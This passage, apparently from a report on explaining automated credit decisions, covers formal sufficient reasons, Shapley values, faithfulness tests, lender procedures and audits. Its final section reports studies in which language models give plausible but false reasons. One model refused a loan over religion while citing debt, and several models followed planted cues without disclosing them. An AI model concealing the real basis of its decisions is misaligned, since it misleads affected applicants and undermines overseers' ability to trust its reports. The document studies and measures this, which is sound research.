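Researchers have recently paid more attention to justifying these choices for a particular use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that a US bank proposed for writing adverse action notices. The procedure ranks notices with a fixed number of reasons by their mean Baseline Shapley contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. They add that different measures of faithfulness can rank explanations differently.

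Under the scoring rule, a two-reason notice based on Shapley values would list history and balance if the reference were the approved customer with 660 points. With all eight profiles as the reference, it would list the missed payment and either history or balance. Only the first notice lists changes that would get her the loan. The lender can confirm this by running its model on the altered files.

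## Explanations that can be proved, and what they cost to compute

Running a model on an altered file shows only what it does with that file. Researchers in formal explanation look for statements about a decision that software can prove hold for every possible input.

### Facts that settle a decision

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Nothing else about the paper could have saved it. In symbols, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for the model's decision f(x) about an applicant x if

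f(z) = f(x) for every file z that matches x on all features in S

The applicant with 500 points has three unfavourable facts in her file. The scoring rule requires 600 points, and the table shows which of these facts guarantee a refusal.

| Fact held fixed | Best score still possible | Guarantees refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Short history (h = 0) | 500 + 10 + 50 = 560 | Yes |
| High balance (c = 0) | 500 + 10 + 50 = 560 | Yes |
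| Missed payment (p = 0) | 500 + 10 + 10 + 90 = 610 | No |

Her refusal has two sufficient reasons, each a single fact. It stands as long as either holds, so she can be approved only if both her history and her balance change. The approval of the customer with 660 points has one minimal reason, made of two facts. A long history and a low balance together guarantee at least 610 points, but neither is enough alone.

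This applicant's sufficient reasons also differ between the scoring rule and the plain points table, 500 + 55h + 55c + 50p, although her Shapley values are the same under both. Under the points table, a short history does not guarantee refusal, because she could still reach 605 points. It takes any two of her three unfavourable facts to guarantee refusal. Her missed payment therefore belongs to two minimal reasons under the points table and to none under the original rule.

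Such a proof can narrow a dispute about data. If the applicant contests her balance and her missed payment but accepts that her history is short, the lender does not have to test every combination of corrections, because her short history alone is enough for a refusal. She may still object to the rule itself.

### How software finds a proof

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual search:

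1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Release one feature and ask whether any values of the released features would change the decision.
3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature.

For the refused applicant, the software first lets her history vary. Her score could then be 500 or 510, and she would be refused either way, so her history can stay free to vary. If her balance varies too, her score could reach 610, which would reverse the refusal, so the software fixes her balance again. If her missed payment varies along with her history, her score could reach at most 560, and she would still be refused. The software therefore returns her high balance as the reason. If it had started with her balance, it would have returned her short history instead.

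The result is minimal, meaning that dropping any fact from it would break the guarantee, but it is not always the shortest reason. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give an example in which two features form a minimal reason, although a third feature would have been enough by itself. They also warn against testing features separately and then letting them vary together. The applicant's history or balance can vary safely while the other is fixed, but letting both vary makes approval possible.

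The second step is easy for a single decision tree. The software follows every branch that agrees with the fixed facts and checks that they all end in the same decision. An ensemble combines many trees, so the software also has to work out which combinations of their branches a single applicant could reach. It translates the trees, the fixed facts and the claim that the decision changes into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a counterexample. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the reason. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations without listing them.

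*Slice and Explain* (2026) describes the same approach for neural networks, with constraints that represent the network and its prediction. A faster method calculates the range of values each unit can take. Bassan and colleagues illustrate it with a small network whose inputs are 0, 1 and 1. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary between 0 and 1. A unit that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ must then lie between 3 and 5. When they carry these ranges through the network, the output for the predicted class lies between 46 and 55, and the output for the other class lies between 15 and 22. The two ranges do not overlap, so the first input cannot change the prediction.

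If the ranges overlapped, the question would remain open, because calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. This method never certifies a false reason, but it may keep facts that an exact solver would drop.

### What the search costs

The simplest way to check every possible applicant is to list them all. With thirty yes/no features, that means 1,073,741,824 cases. A computer that checks a million cases per second would finish in about 18 minutes, but with sixty features it would take more than 36,000 years.

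Barceló and colleagues studied which tasks have methods that always avoid this growth. They compared neural networks, decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), and linear models with yes/no features and a pass mark. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

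| Task | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that reverse a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| Count the approvals among all ways to complete a partly filled file | Hard | Easy | Hard |

One counterexample is enough to refute a proposed reason for a neural network's decision, but proving that none exists may require an enormous search. Finding the shortest reason also requires searching all the sets of facts that might be sufficient.

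With a linear model, software can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision, then add them in that order until the decision is certain. Under the plain points table, fixing only the applicant's short history leaves a maximum score of 605 points. Fixing her high balance as well lowers the maximum to 550, so the shortest reason has two facts.

Finding the shortest reason for a decision is hard even for decision trees, which are easy to read. The step-by-step search can quickly find a minimal reason, meaning one from which nothing can be removed, because each check is easy. Counting approvals is hard for linear models in general, but fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a typical points table.

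These results describe the models in each class that are hardest to explain, so they do not show that a particular model is impossible to explain. A large network might reject every applicant with an unpaid default, and a solver might prove this almost immediately. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, and they call for research into what makes models hard to explain in practice. A short reason may exist even when finding it takes a long time.

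### When exact Shapley values are affordable

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how software can calculate exact Shapley values for decision trees without going through every set of features. If a forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, each feature's Shapley value is the average of its values in the individual trees, so the software can handle one tree at a time and use its branches to simplify the calculation.

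For other models, how hard the shares are to compute depends on which output they divide. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, when features are statistically independent, exact Shapley values are as hard to compute as the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees but hard for logistic regression. A lender that uses logistic regression can avoid this difficulty by dividing the points instead of the probability, because the points are a simple sum.

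Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found a similar difference for tree ensembles. Exact values are easy to compute when the ensemble outputs a number and the analyst uses either a single reference profile or independent draws for the absent features. They are hard to compute when the ensemble outputs a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", because the trees vote on the class and an analyst cannot add up the values from separate trees.

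Drawing absent values from similar people in a data set makes the calculation hard even for one decision tree. Independent draws, which Janzing and colleagues recommended for causal reasons, therefore also require less computation here. For neural networks, the calculation is hard even with a single reference profile.

A lender that uses boosted trees can calculate each input's exact share of an applicant's score, though perhaps not of the decision. Calculating the shares exactly removes sampling error but does not change what a share means.

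### How far proofs reach in practice

Recent experiments mostly use small image classifiers, whose features are pixels. Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike to make a smaller network, built so that any reason proved for it also holds for the original. If the proof fails, their software tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample does not work there, the software splits some of the merged units and tries again. This reduced computing time by 36% to 56%.

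Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate a joint limit on the effect of many pixels, so they can release those pixels together. The table gives averages per image. For Bassan and colleagues, the times are for complete searches, but the sizes are from searches that they stopped at the stated limit.

| Images and network | Researchers | Time | Pixels in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two hidden layers of ten units | Boumazouza and colleagues | 9 seconds | 225 of 784 |
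| Handwritten digits | Bassan and colleagues | 2 minutes | 204 of 784 after 100 seconds |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | Boumazouza and colleagues | 7 seconds | 322 |
| Traffic signs | Bassan and colleagues | 2.8 hours | 231 after 10,000 seconds |
| Everyday objects | Bassan and colleagues | 20 minutes | 308 after 1,000 seconds |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-2B | Boumazouza and colleagues | 32 minutes | 548 or 783 of 1,024 |

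The times are not directly comparable because the networks and computers differed. ResNet-2B, a test network with five convolutional and two linear layers, was too complex for exact methods, which ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues report that their main search released 476 pixels from the reason on average and the complete procedure only 241, but they do not explain the difference. In both cases, more than half of the image remained in the reason. Their method also produced longer reasons than the older one on one of the four smaller networks.

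The guarantees are narrower than the one in the scoring example. In the ResNet-2B experiment, the released pixels could change by at most 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range. A comparable proof for a lender might cover small changes in income, but not every possible income. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the stronger definition, in which the released features can take any value in their range. Such proofs can be slow even for unusual networks with binary signals. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) also tests a second type of solver because the first took hours.

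A loan file has far fewer features than these images, which should help, but a lender would probably want guarantees over the full range of each feature. The image experiments do not show how long computing such guarantees would take.

Sampling is faster but much less reliable. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors, which looks for sufficient reasons by trying random variations. It took about a second or less per image. Its reasons were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the everyday objects, even though the test allowed only small changes to the other pixels.

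### When a proved reason is too long

A person can view 204 highlighted pixels as a single picture, but a refused borrower could hardly use a list of 204 facts. American loan refusal notices usually give no more than four reasons.

Some long reasons result from imprecise ranges, and a better solver could shorten them. Others result from the model itself, even when its rule is simple. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least 16 of 30 favourable features, and an applicant has none. The shortest reason that guarantees her refusal lists 15 unfavourable features, because holding only 14 fixed would leave 16 that could be favourable.

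A lender could accept a weaker guarantee, in which the facts in S lead to the same decision with at least a stated probability δ:

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S) ≥ δ

If each of the other features is independently as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, seven unfavourable facts are enough for a 95% probability of refusal in this example. Researchers have studied such reasons for decision trees, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) studies them for linear models.

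The probability can make an irrelevant fact look like a reason. Under the scoring rule, 75% of profiles with a missed payment lead to refusal, but so do 75% of those without one. A lender should therefore report its overall refusal rate as well. It should also calculate the probability from realistic applicants, because their features are rarely independent or evenly split.

Adding a true fact can weaken a probabilistic reason. For example, an applicant has a long history, a high balance and a missed payment. Her missed payment alone gives a 75% probability of refusal, but her missed payment and long history together give only 50%. By contrast, adding facts to a proved reason never breaks its guarantee. The step-by-step search relies on this property, but a search for short probabilistic reasons cannot.

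### Must a short explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argued that an explanation matching a model in every case could replace the model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of this argument. He measures the complexity of a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that produces the same output as f for every input. He treats an explanation g as a simpler model that imitates f, and proves that if

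K(g) < K(f) − c

for a constant c, then g and f must disagree on at least one input. The proof is short. If they always agreed, the program for g would also compute f, so f would have a shorter program than its shortest one.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or whether any of those inputs match a real applicant's file. A model's size is also a poor guide to its Kolmogorov complexity, because a network with a million weights might compute the one-line scoring rule. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so a lender usually cannot tell how much simpler its model could be.

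Rao also makes the stronger claim that, for models whose yes/no answers are completely random, nearly any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. The proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, and the claim cannot be right as stated. A program that stored the correct answers for 80% of inputs and answered "refuse" for the rest would be about a fifth shorter than the table but wrong for only about 10% of inputs. Lending models are also far from random, because training fits them to regularities in the data.

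Explanations of a single case can be much simpler, as Rao acknowledges. If a score changes by at most 5 points for every £1,000 of income, and nothing else changes, an applicant's present score is within 10 points of the score she would get at any income within £2,000 of her own. Rao's extension of this result to larger neighbourhoods around a case is less convincing, because it does not count the memory needed to store a separate value for each part of the neighbourhood.

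Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. That argument concerns explanations that imitate a whole model, whereas the EU's Court of Justice requires an account of how a company used one person's data. Rao's conclusion therefore does not confirm the worry, examined by Brkan and Bonnet (2020) in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR’s Quest for Explanation*, that the European right to explanation could be a "fata morgana", or mirage. A lender using the scoring rule could tell the refused applicant that her short account history rules out approval whatever else is in her file, which is exactly true and much simpler than the rule.

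## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Before a lender sends out automated explanations, someone has to approve the tool that writes them. Proving each explanation correct can take too long for a large model, so this person usually has to test the tool on a sample of decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded American lenders in 2022, in guidance it has since withdrawn, to "validate the accuracy" of methods that approximate a complex model. The Bureau did not specify how, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

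### Predicting changes in the score

Some tools give each feature a number. If the numbers are right, their sum for any set of features should predict how much the score changes when someone alters those features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the average squared error of such predictions as a measure called infidelity. For features that switch between two values, it is

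infidelity = average over D of [ Σ φᵢ − (s(x) − s(x without D)) ]²

D is the set of altered features, and the sum is the total of φᵢ, the number the tool assigns to feature i, for all features in D. The function s measures how strongly the model supports its decision about applicant x. "x without D" is her file after the tester replaces the features in D with reference values. When the scoring rule refuses an applicant, support for the refusal falls as her points rise, so s(x) − s(x without D) is the number of points she gains. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0.

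In the previous sections, the applicant with 500 points had Shapley values of 55, 55 and 50 for history, balance and payments, and single changes of 10, 10 and 50. The table gives the infidelity of each list, using the approved customer with 660 points as the reference.

| Alterations tested | Shapley values | Single changes |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 1,350 | 0 |
| Every set of one, two or three features | 1,157 | 2,314 |

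The single changes score better when the tester alters one feature at a time, and the Shapley values score better when she also alters several together. Yeh and colleagues likewise found that the best explanation depends on which alterations the tester uses. A vendor's infidelity figure therefore means little unless the vendor also states which alterations it used.

Vendors may also advertise stability, meaning that nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical explanations. Yeh and colleagues show that a constant explanation is the most stable. A tool that told every applicant she had missed a payment would score perfectly on stability, so stability is a useful measure only alongside a test that involves the model.

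### Removing or keeping the named features

Refusal notices list reasons without numbers, so they need different tests. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two in 2020 for programs that classify text. If R is the set of features that a notice names, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester replaces the named features and checks how much support the decision loses. A large loss is good, because it suggests that the decision depended on those features. To measure sufficiency, she keeps the named features and replaces all the others. A small loss is then good, because it suggests that the named features alone can support the decision. This requirement is much weaker than the one for the sufficient reasons of the previous section, which must hold for every possible value of the other features.

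Longer notices tend to score better on both measures. A notice that named all three of the applicant's features would score 160 points on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, the best possible results. A tester should therefore compare notices of the same length.

### Two notices for one applicant

Suppose two tools each write a notice giving the applicant with 500 points two reasons. One notice lists her short history and high balance, {h, c}, and the other lists her short history and missed payment, {h, p}. The tester again takes the replacement values from the customer with 660 points.

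| Test | {h, c} | {h, p} | Better notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace both named features (more points gained is better) | 110 | 60 | {h, c} |
| Replace each named feature separately and average the gains (more is better) | 10 | 30 | {h, p} |
| Keep the named features and replace the remaining one (fewer points gained is better) | 50 | 10 | {h, p} |

A long history and a low balance earn the 90 points only when they occur together. A tester who replaces features one at a time never sees those points, so the missed payment looks more important in that test.

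If the applicant wants to know what would have got her the loan, the tester should replace both features and check the decision as well as the points. Replacing history and balance gets her the loan, but replacing history and payments does not. A tester who relied on either of the other rows would choose the tool with the less useful notice.

### Randomised models and planted rules

A tester can also change the model and check whether the explanations change with it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing trained weights with random numbers. Some methods still highlighted much the same parts of the pictures, so the highlighting could not have reflected what the networks had learned.

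With a credit tool, the tester can make a change whose effect she knows in advance. If she swaps the roles of history and payments, the scoring rule becomes

Points = 500 + 50h + 10c + 10p + 90cp

and the two features should trade places in the applicant's explanation. Checking only that something changes would be too lenient, because a tool that printed random numbers would pass.

A tester who writes the whole model herself knows how it reaches its decisions. She could use the postcode lender from the first section, whose model never uses income. As an earlier section showed, a tool that fills in missing features from similar people would attribute half of the refusal to income, so it would fail the test. The right answer is less obvious when features interact, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether the tool should report the effects of changing single features or Shapley values.

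Testing only on tiny models can make a tool look better than it is, so the tester should also plant her rule in a model with about as many inputs as the lender's, some of them closely related to each other.

### Files that could not exist

Most of these tests run the model on altered files, some of which could not belong to a real person. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) simulates 50,000 credit card customers. One feature counts the accounts on which a customer fell behind in the past twelve months, and another counts those in the past six. One declined applicant has a twelve-month count of four and a six-month count of two. If a tester changes only the twelve-month count to zero, the file shows no late accounts in the past year but two in the past six months.

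The training data contained no such files, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. The resulting change in score can make an unimportant feature look decisive or an important one look irrelevant. The test would show how the model treats an impossible customer, so it can't be used to judge whether a real customer's notice is faithful.

Nair and colleagues suggest replacing closely related features together. They combined their ten features into five groups, such as late payments and credit inquiries. Grouping makes the altered files more realistic but changes the Shapley values. For the declined applicant, the three late-payment features have separate values of 1.850, 0.984 and 1.712 on the log-odds scale, or 4.546 in total. As one group, their value is 4.476, while the value for the age of the applicant's oldest credit account rises from 1.565 to 1.785.

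*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large value for a group of features doesn't identify which item belongs in the notice. If the card features as a group count against an applicant, the cause could be high use of her credit limit, a high balance or a low limit. The lender has a more reliable calculation but still has to find out which of these to report.

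A tester can avoid invented files by comparing the applicant with real people who share the named features. She can also delete features from the training data and retrain the model on the reduced files. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining in 2019 for image networks. But the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about that decision.

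### Choosing what the test should measure

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures can each rank a different explanation of the same decision first. They construct a model with four yes/no features and three explanations of one output for which this happens. The conflict doesn't require an erratic model, because switching on another feature never lowers this model's output.

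They describe a measure of faithfulness as a combination of three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester runs through the model;
- the assessment, meaning what counts as a good result for each comparison;
- the aggregation, meaning how the tester combines the results into one figure.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e for applicant x is

Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

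where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ assesses each comparison ω, and A aggregates the assessments, usually by taking their average. Shanklin and colleagues express eight published measures in this form and show that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. In the example of the two notices, replacing features together and replacing them separately both count points gained. Only the comparisons differ, and that is enough to reverse the ranking.

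Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because "accurate" is an incomplete requirement until someone states what the explanation claims. A notice that lists a missed payment might claim that the refusal depended on it, that it was enough for a refusal, or that it accounted for a large share of the lost points. A measure can test one of these claims and be useless for the others, so more precise measurement would not settle the disagreement. They want people to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

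This account of the two notices is convincing because every figure in that table is correct. With it, the person approving a tool can start by writing down the claims in the notices.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the procedure of Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure produces reasons for an adverse action notice:

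1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using Baseline Shapley.
4. List the factors with the largest shares.

In one of Nair and colleagues' examples, the model gives an applicant a 29.4% probability of default, and the lender declines anyone above 25%. The procedure attributes 59% of the difference from the reference profile to credit age and 36% to credit inquiries. The notice would therefore give credit age as the main reason.

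Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and the official interpretation of Regulation B already suggests a comparison with people who barely passed. A close reference also serves the law's educational purpose, because it shows her where she fell short.

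The procedure allows such a reference, but the example uses a much stronger profile, with only a 1.6% probability of default. The applicant's log-odds are −0.88 and the reference's are −4.12, a difference of 3.24. The 25% limit corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, so she missed approval by only 0.22. The procedure therefore divides up a gap almost 15 times as large as the one she had to close. Her three inquiries in the past year alone account for 1.01, so she would probably have been approved without them, even with her short credit history.

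How to treat joint effects remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when an applicant has both. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would remove the full 4. If the lender had recorded an applicant's card use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

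Ranking features by what each would change alone does not always work. When either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. The scoring rule's 90-point bonus works this way. Baseline Shapley produces the more useful notice for the applicant with 500 points, but in Shanklin and colleagues' example, ranking by single changes would be more useful.

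Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the law that settles whether the factors with the largest shares are the principal reasons. Regulation B requires the actual principal reasons but does not define them that way. They leave for future work whether the procedure's assessment and aggregation are justified. A lender can use the procedure to list candidate reasons, but it should still run the model with those features changed, separately and together, before it sends the notice.

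### Doubts about the measures

Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who found that measures of fidelity "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Steve Azzolin and colleagues doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal when designing graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects. Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explanations and found that they did not capture the same thing.

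These findings are a good reason not to buy a tool because of a single fidelity score. They count less against a narrow test with a definite answer. For example, a lender can run the model once to find out whether a particular applicant would have been approved with a longer history and a lower balance. Shanklin and colleagues' framework helps a tester choose such questions, but it does not make an unstable measure stable.

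*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that better statistics cannot fix, which arises when the provider's interests conflict with those of the person receiving the explanation. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. Because no explanation is uniquely correct, the provider can find one that suits it, even without deliberately tricking a particular explanation method. Any explanation is also limited to the model's coarse and incomplete representation of the world.

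This is easy to do with the scoring rule. Suppose the lender would prefer not to mention account history, because the feature shuts out recent immigrants. It uses the average of all eight profiles as its reference, which gives the missed payment the largest Shapley value and history and balance equal values. The lender breaks the tie in favour of balance and sends a notice that names {c, p}. If anyone asks for evidence, it reports that replacing each named feature separately gains an average of 30 points, compared with 10 for {h, c}. All of these numbers are correct, but the applicant never learns that her short history alone ruled out approval.

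Bordt and colleagues' argument is strongest when the lender chooses the method, the reference and the test, and the applicant sees only the result. It is much weaker if a regulator fixes those choices in advance and an auditor can run the model, because the lender cannot choose what its model produces for a file that somebody else selects. In the example, an auditor would need only a few runs to find that {h, c} leads to approval and {c, p} does not. Opposed interests are therefore a reason to give outsiders access to the model and to distrust any explanation that nobody outside the lender can check.

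### Tests of commercial tools

Blattner and colleagues carried out a large independent test with FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology. Six companies took part in the work on adverse action notices, and the researchers added their own versions of SHAP and LIME. The models used real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and included logistic regression and complex models with hundreds of features.

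The researchers selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10%, which they treated as a refusal. They asked for the four features that drove each refusal, the usual maximum for a notice, and tested the answers in two ways:

- Lookalikes: they searched for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the lookalike too.
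- Changed files: they moved the four features in a favourable direction and checked how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they did the same with four random features and with the features most closely correlated with the named ones.

The table gives average results. The Shapley row covers tools that listed the features with the largest harmful contributions.

| How the four features were chosen | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Applicants approved after the change, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved after the change, logistic regression |
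|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than random choice. It did much better when the model was a logistic regression, probably because LIME itself fits a simple weighted sum. The tools in the Shapley row beat both random and closely correlated features on every complex model.

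A small difference in settings could make a good method unreliable. Some tools ranked features by the absolute size of their Shapley values, which mixes features that counted against the applicant with features that counted in her favor. With these tools, the complex models approved between 15% and 24% of the lookalikes. A buyer who checks only that a product "uses SHAP" would miss this difference in settings.

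Even with the best tool, changing the four features it identified got only 15% of applicants approved by the complex models. The other notices could still have been true, because many applicants were far above the 10% limit and four features can have only a limited effect in a model that uses hundreds. But a refused applicant could easily believe that fixing four things would be enough, and for most of these people it would not have been.

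A tester needs both the lookalike test, which uses real people's files, and the changed-file test, which can expose a false reason that passes the lookalike test. Suppose the postcode lender says it refused a woman because of her low income. If everyone with a low income lives in a district the model rejects, the model refuses all her lookalikes too, so the false reason passes the lookalike test. The changed-file test exposes it, because raising the income in her file doesn't change the model's decision.

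The study has other limits that matter to a buyer. Blattner and colleagues did not know the true reasons for any refusal, so they could compare tools only with one another and with the random and correlated features. Because the credit bureau had masked some feature descriptions, they could not test how lenders turn features into the sentences that applicants read. They also kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender cannot look up how a particular product performed and must repeat the tests itself.

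### A test procedure

The person approving a tool could proceed in this order:

1. Write down what a notice claims, in a form that a run of the model can refute. One example is "with these entries at the level of a barely approved customer, we would have approved you". For people who fall far short, the claim may have to be weaker, such as "these entries cost you more than closely related ones". Fix the reference, the tests and the pass marks before seeing any results.
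2. Run the stored model on the stored files and confirm that it reproduces the original scores.
3. Try the tool on models with planted rules, including one with an input that the model ignores and one with features that interact. Swap the roles of two features and check that the explanation follows.
4. Draw a random sample of real refusals. Replace the named features separately and together, then keep them and replace the rest. Compare the results with those for random and closely correlated features.
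5. Look for altered files that could not exist. Repeat the tests with related features moved together, and find out how the model treated real lookalikes.
6. Repeat the tests with another defensible reference and, if the software samples at random, with another random seed. Count how many notices change their reasons.
7. Compare the final wording of the notices with the features behind them, since a correct result can become a wrong or empty sentence.

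The lender should reject a tool that gets a planted rule wrong, because the correct answer is known in that test. For real cases, the strength of a clean result depends on the sample size. If 1% of notices were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false notice. The lender should repeat the procedure whenever it replaces the model or changes the tool's settings.

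An outside auditor can do the same work only if the lender provides:

- the exact version of the model that made the decisions, with permission to run it on any file;
- the inputs, scores and notices for every refusal in the period under review;
- the explanation software, its settings and reference profiles, and the table that turns features into sentences;
- enough records of other applicants to judge whether an altered file is realistic and to find lookalikes;
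- a record of the other tools and settings that the lender tried, with their results.

The auditor should draw the sample and choose the alterations, because a lender that selected the cases could leave out the ones its tool gets wrong.

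## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

The tests in the previous section assume that one program makes the decision and another explains it. A language model does both, and it can write a fluent reason for any outcome. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two copies of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one and approved the other. Both times it wrote about the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It called the ratio an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither explanation gave religion as a factor.

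### Why fluency is no evidence

Developers first train a language model on a vast collection of human writing to continue a text piece by piece. They then train it further, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Human writing contains many sensible reasons for refusing a loan, so the model can produce one when the context calls for it. Neither stage of training normally checks the stated reason against the computation that led to the decision, so a plausible false reason can earn the same reward as a true one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) observes that models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relationship to that computation.

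The timing of a stated reason also matters. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can affect the answer because the model's later output depends on its earlier text. An explanation requested after the decision cannot have affected it and can at best describe it correctly.

Many recent language models, known as reasoning models, write a long chain of thought and then a separate, shorter answer. A refused applicant would probably see only the answer. Researchers can ask whether each text names the factors that affected the decision, and whether the answer depended on the steps written in the chain of thought.

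### Planting a cue

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions for language models, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Later researchers found the same in reasoning models. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models used a hint in the question while writing that they saw none.

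Anthropic published rates for two reasoning models in 2025. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a similar test to 12 models whose weights are public, including several that were their developers' flagships in early 2026. The test has four steps:

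1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. One cue claims that a Stanford professor favours this answer, and another that the model chose it in an earlier conversation.
3. Count the cue as influential only if the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the chain of thought openly relies on the cue.

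Young tested models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought disclosed the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns come from a cruder keyword search, so they are not directly comparable with the first.

| Model | Cue disclosed, according to the judge | Keywords in the chain of thought | Keywords in the visible answer |
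|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The gap between the last two columns matters most to an applicant. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a cue changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them the cue appeared in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answer would have missed the cue in about two-thirds of these cases.

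Disclosure also depended on the kind of cue. Models disclosed a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. This should worry a lender whose files contain a broker's recommendation or a note about a previous refusal, since both resemble the cues that models disclosed least.

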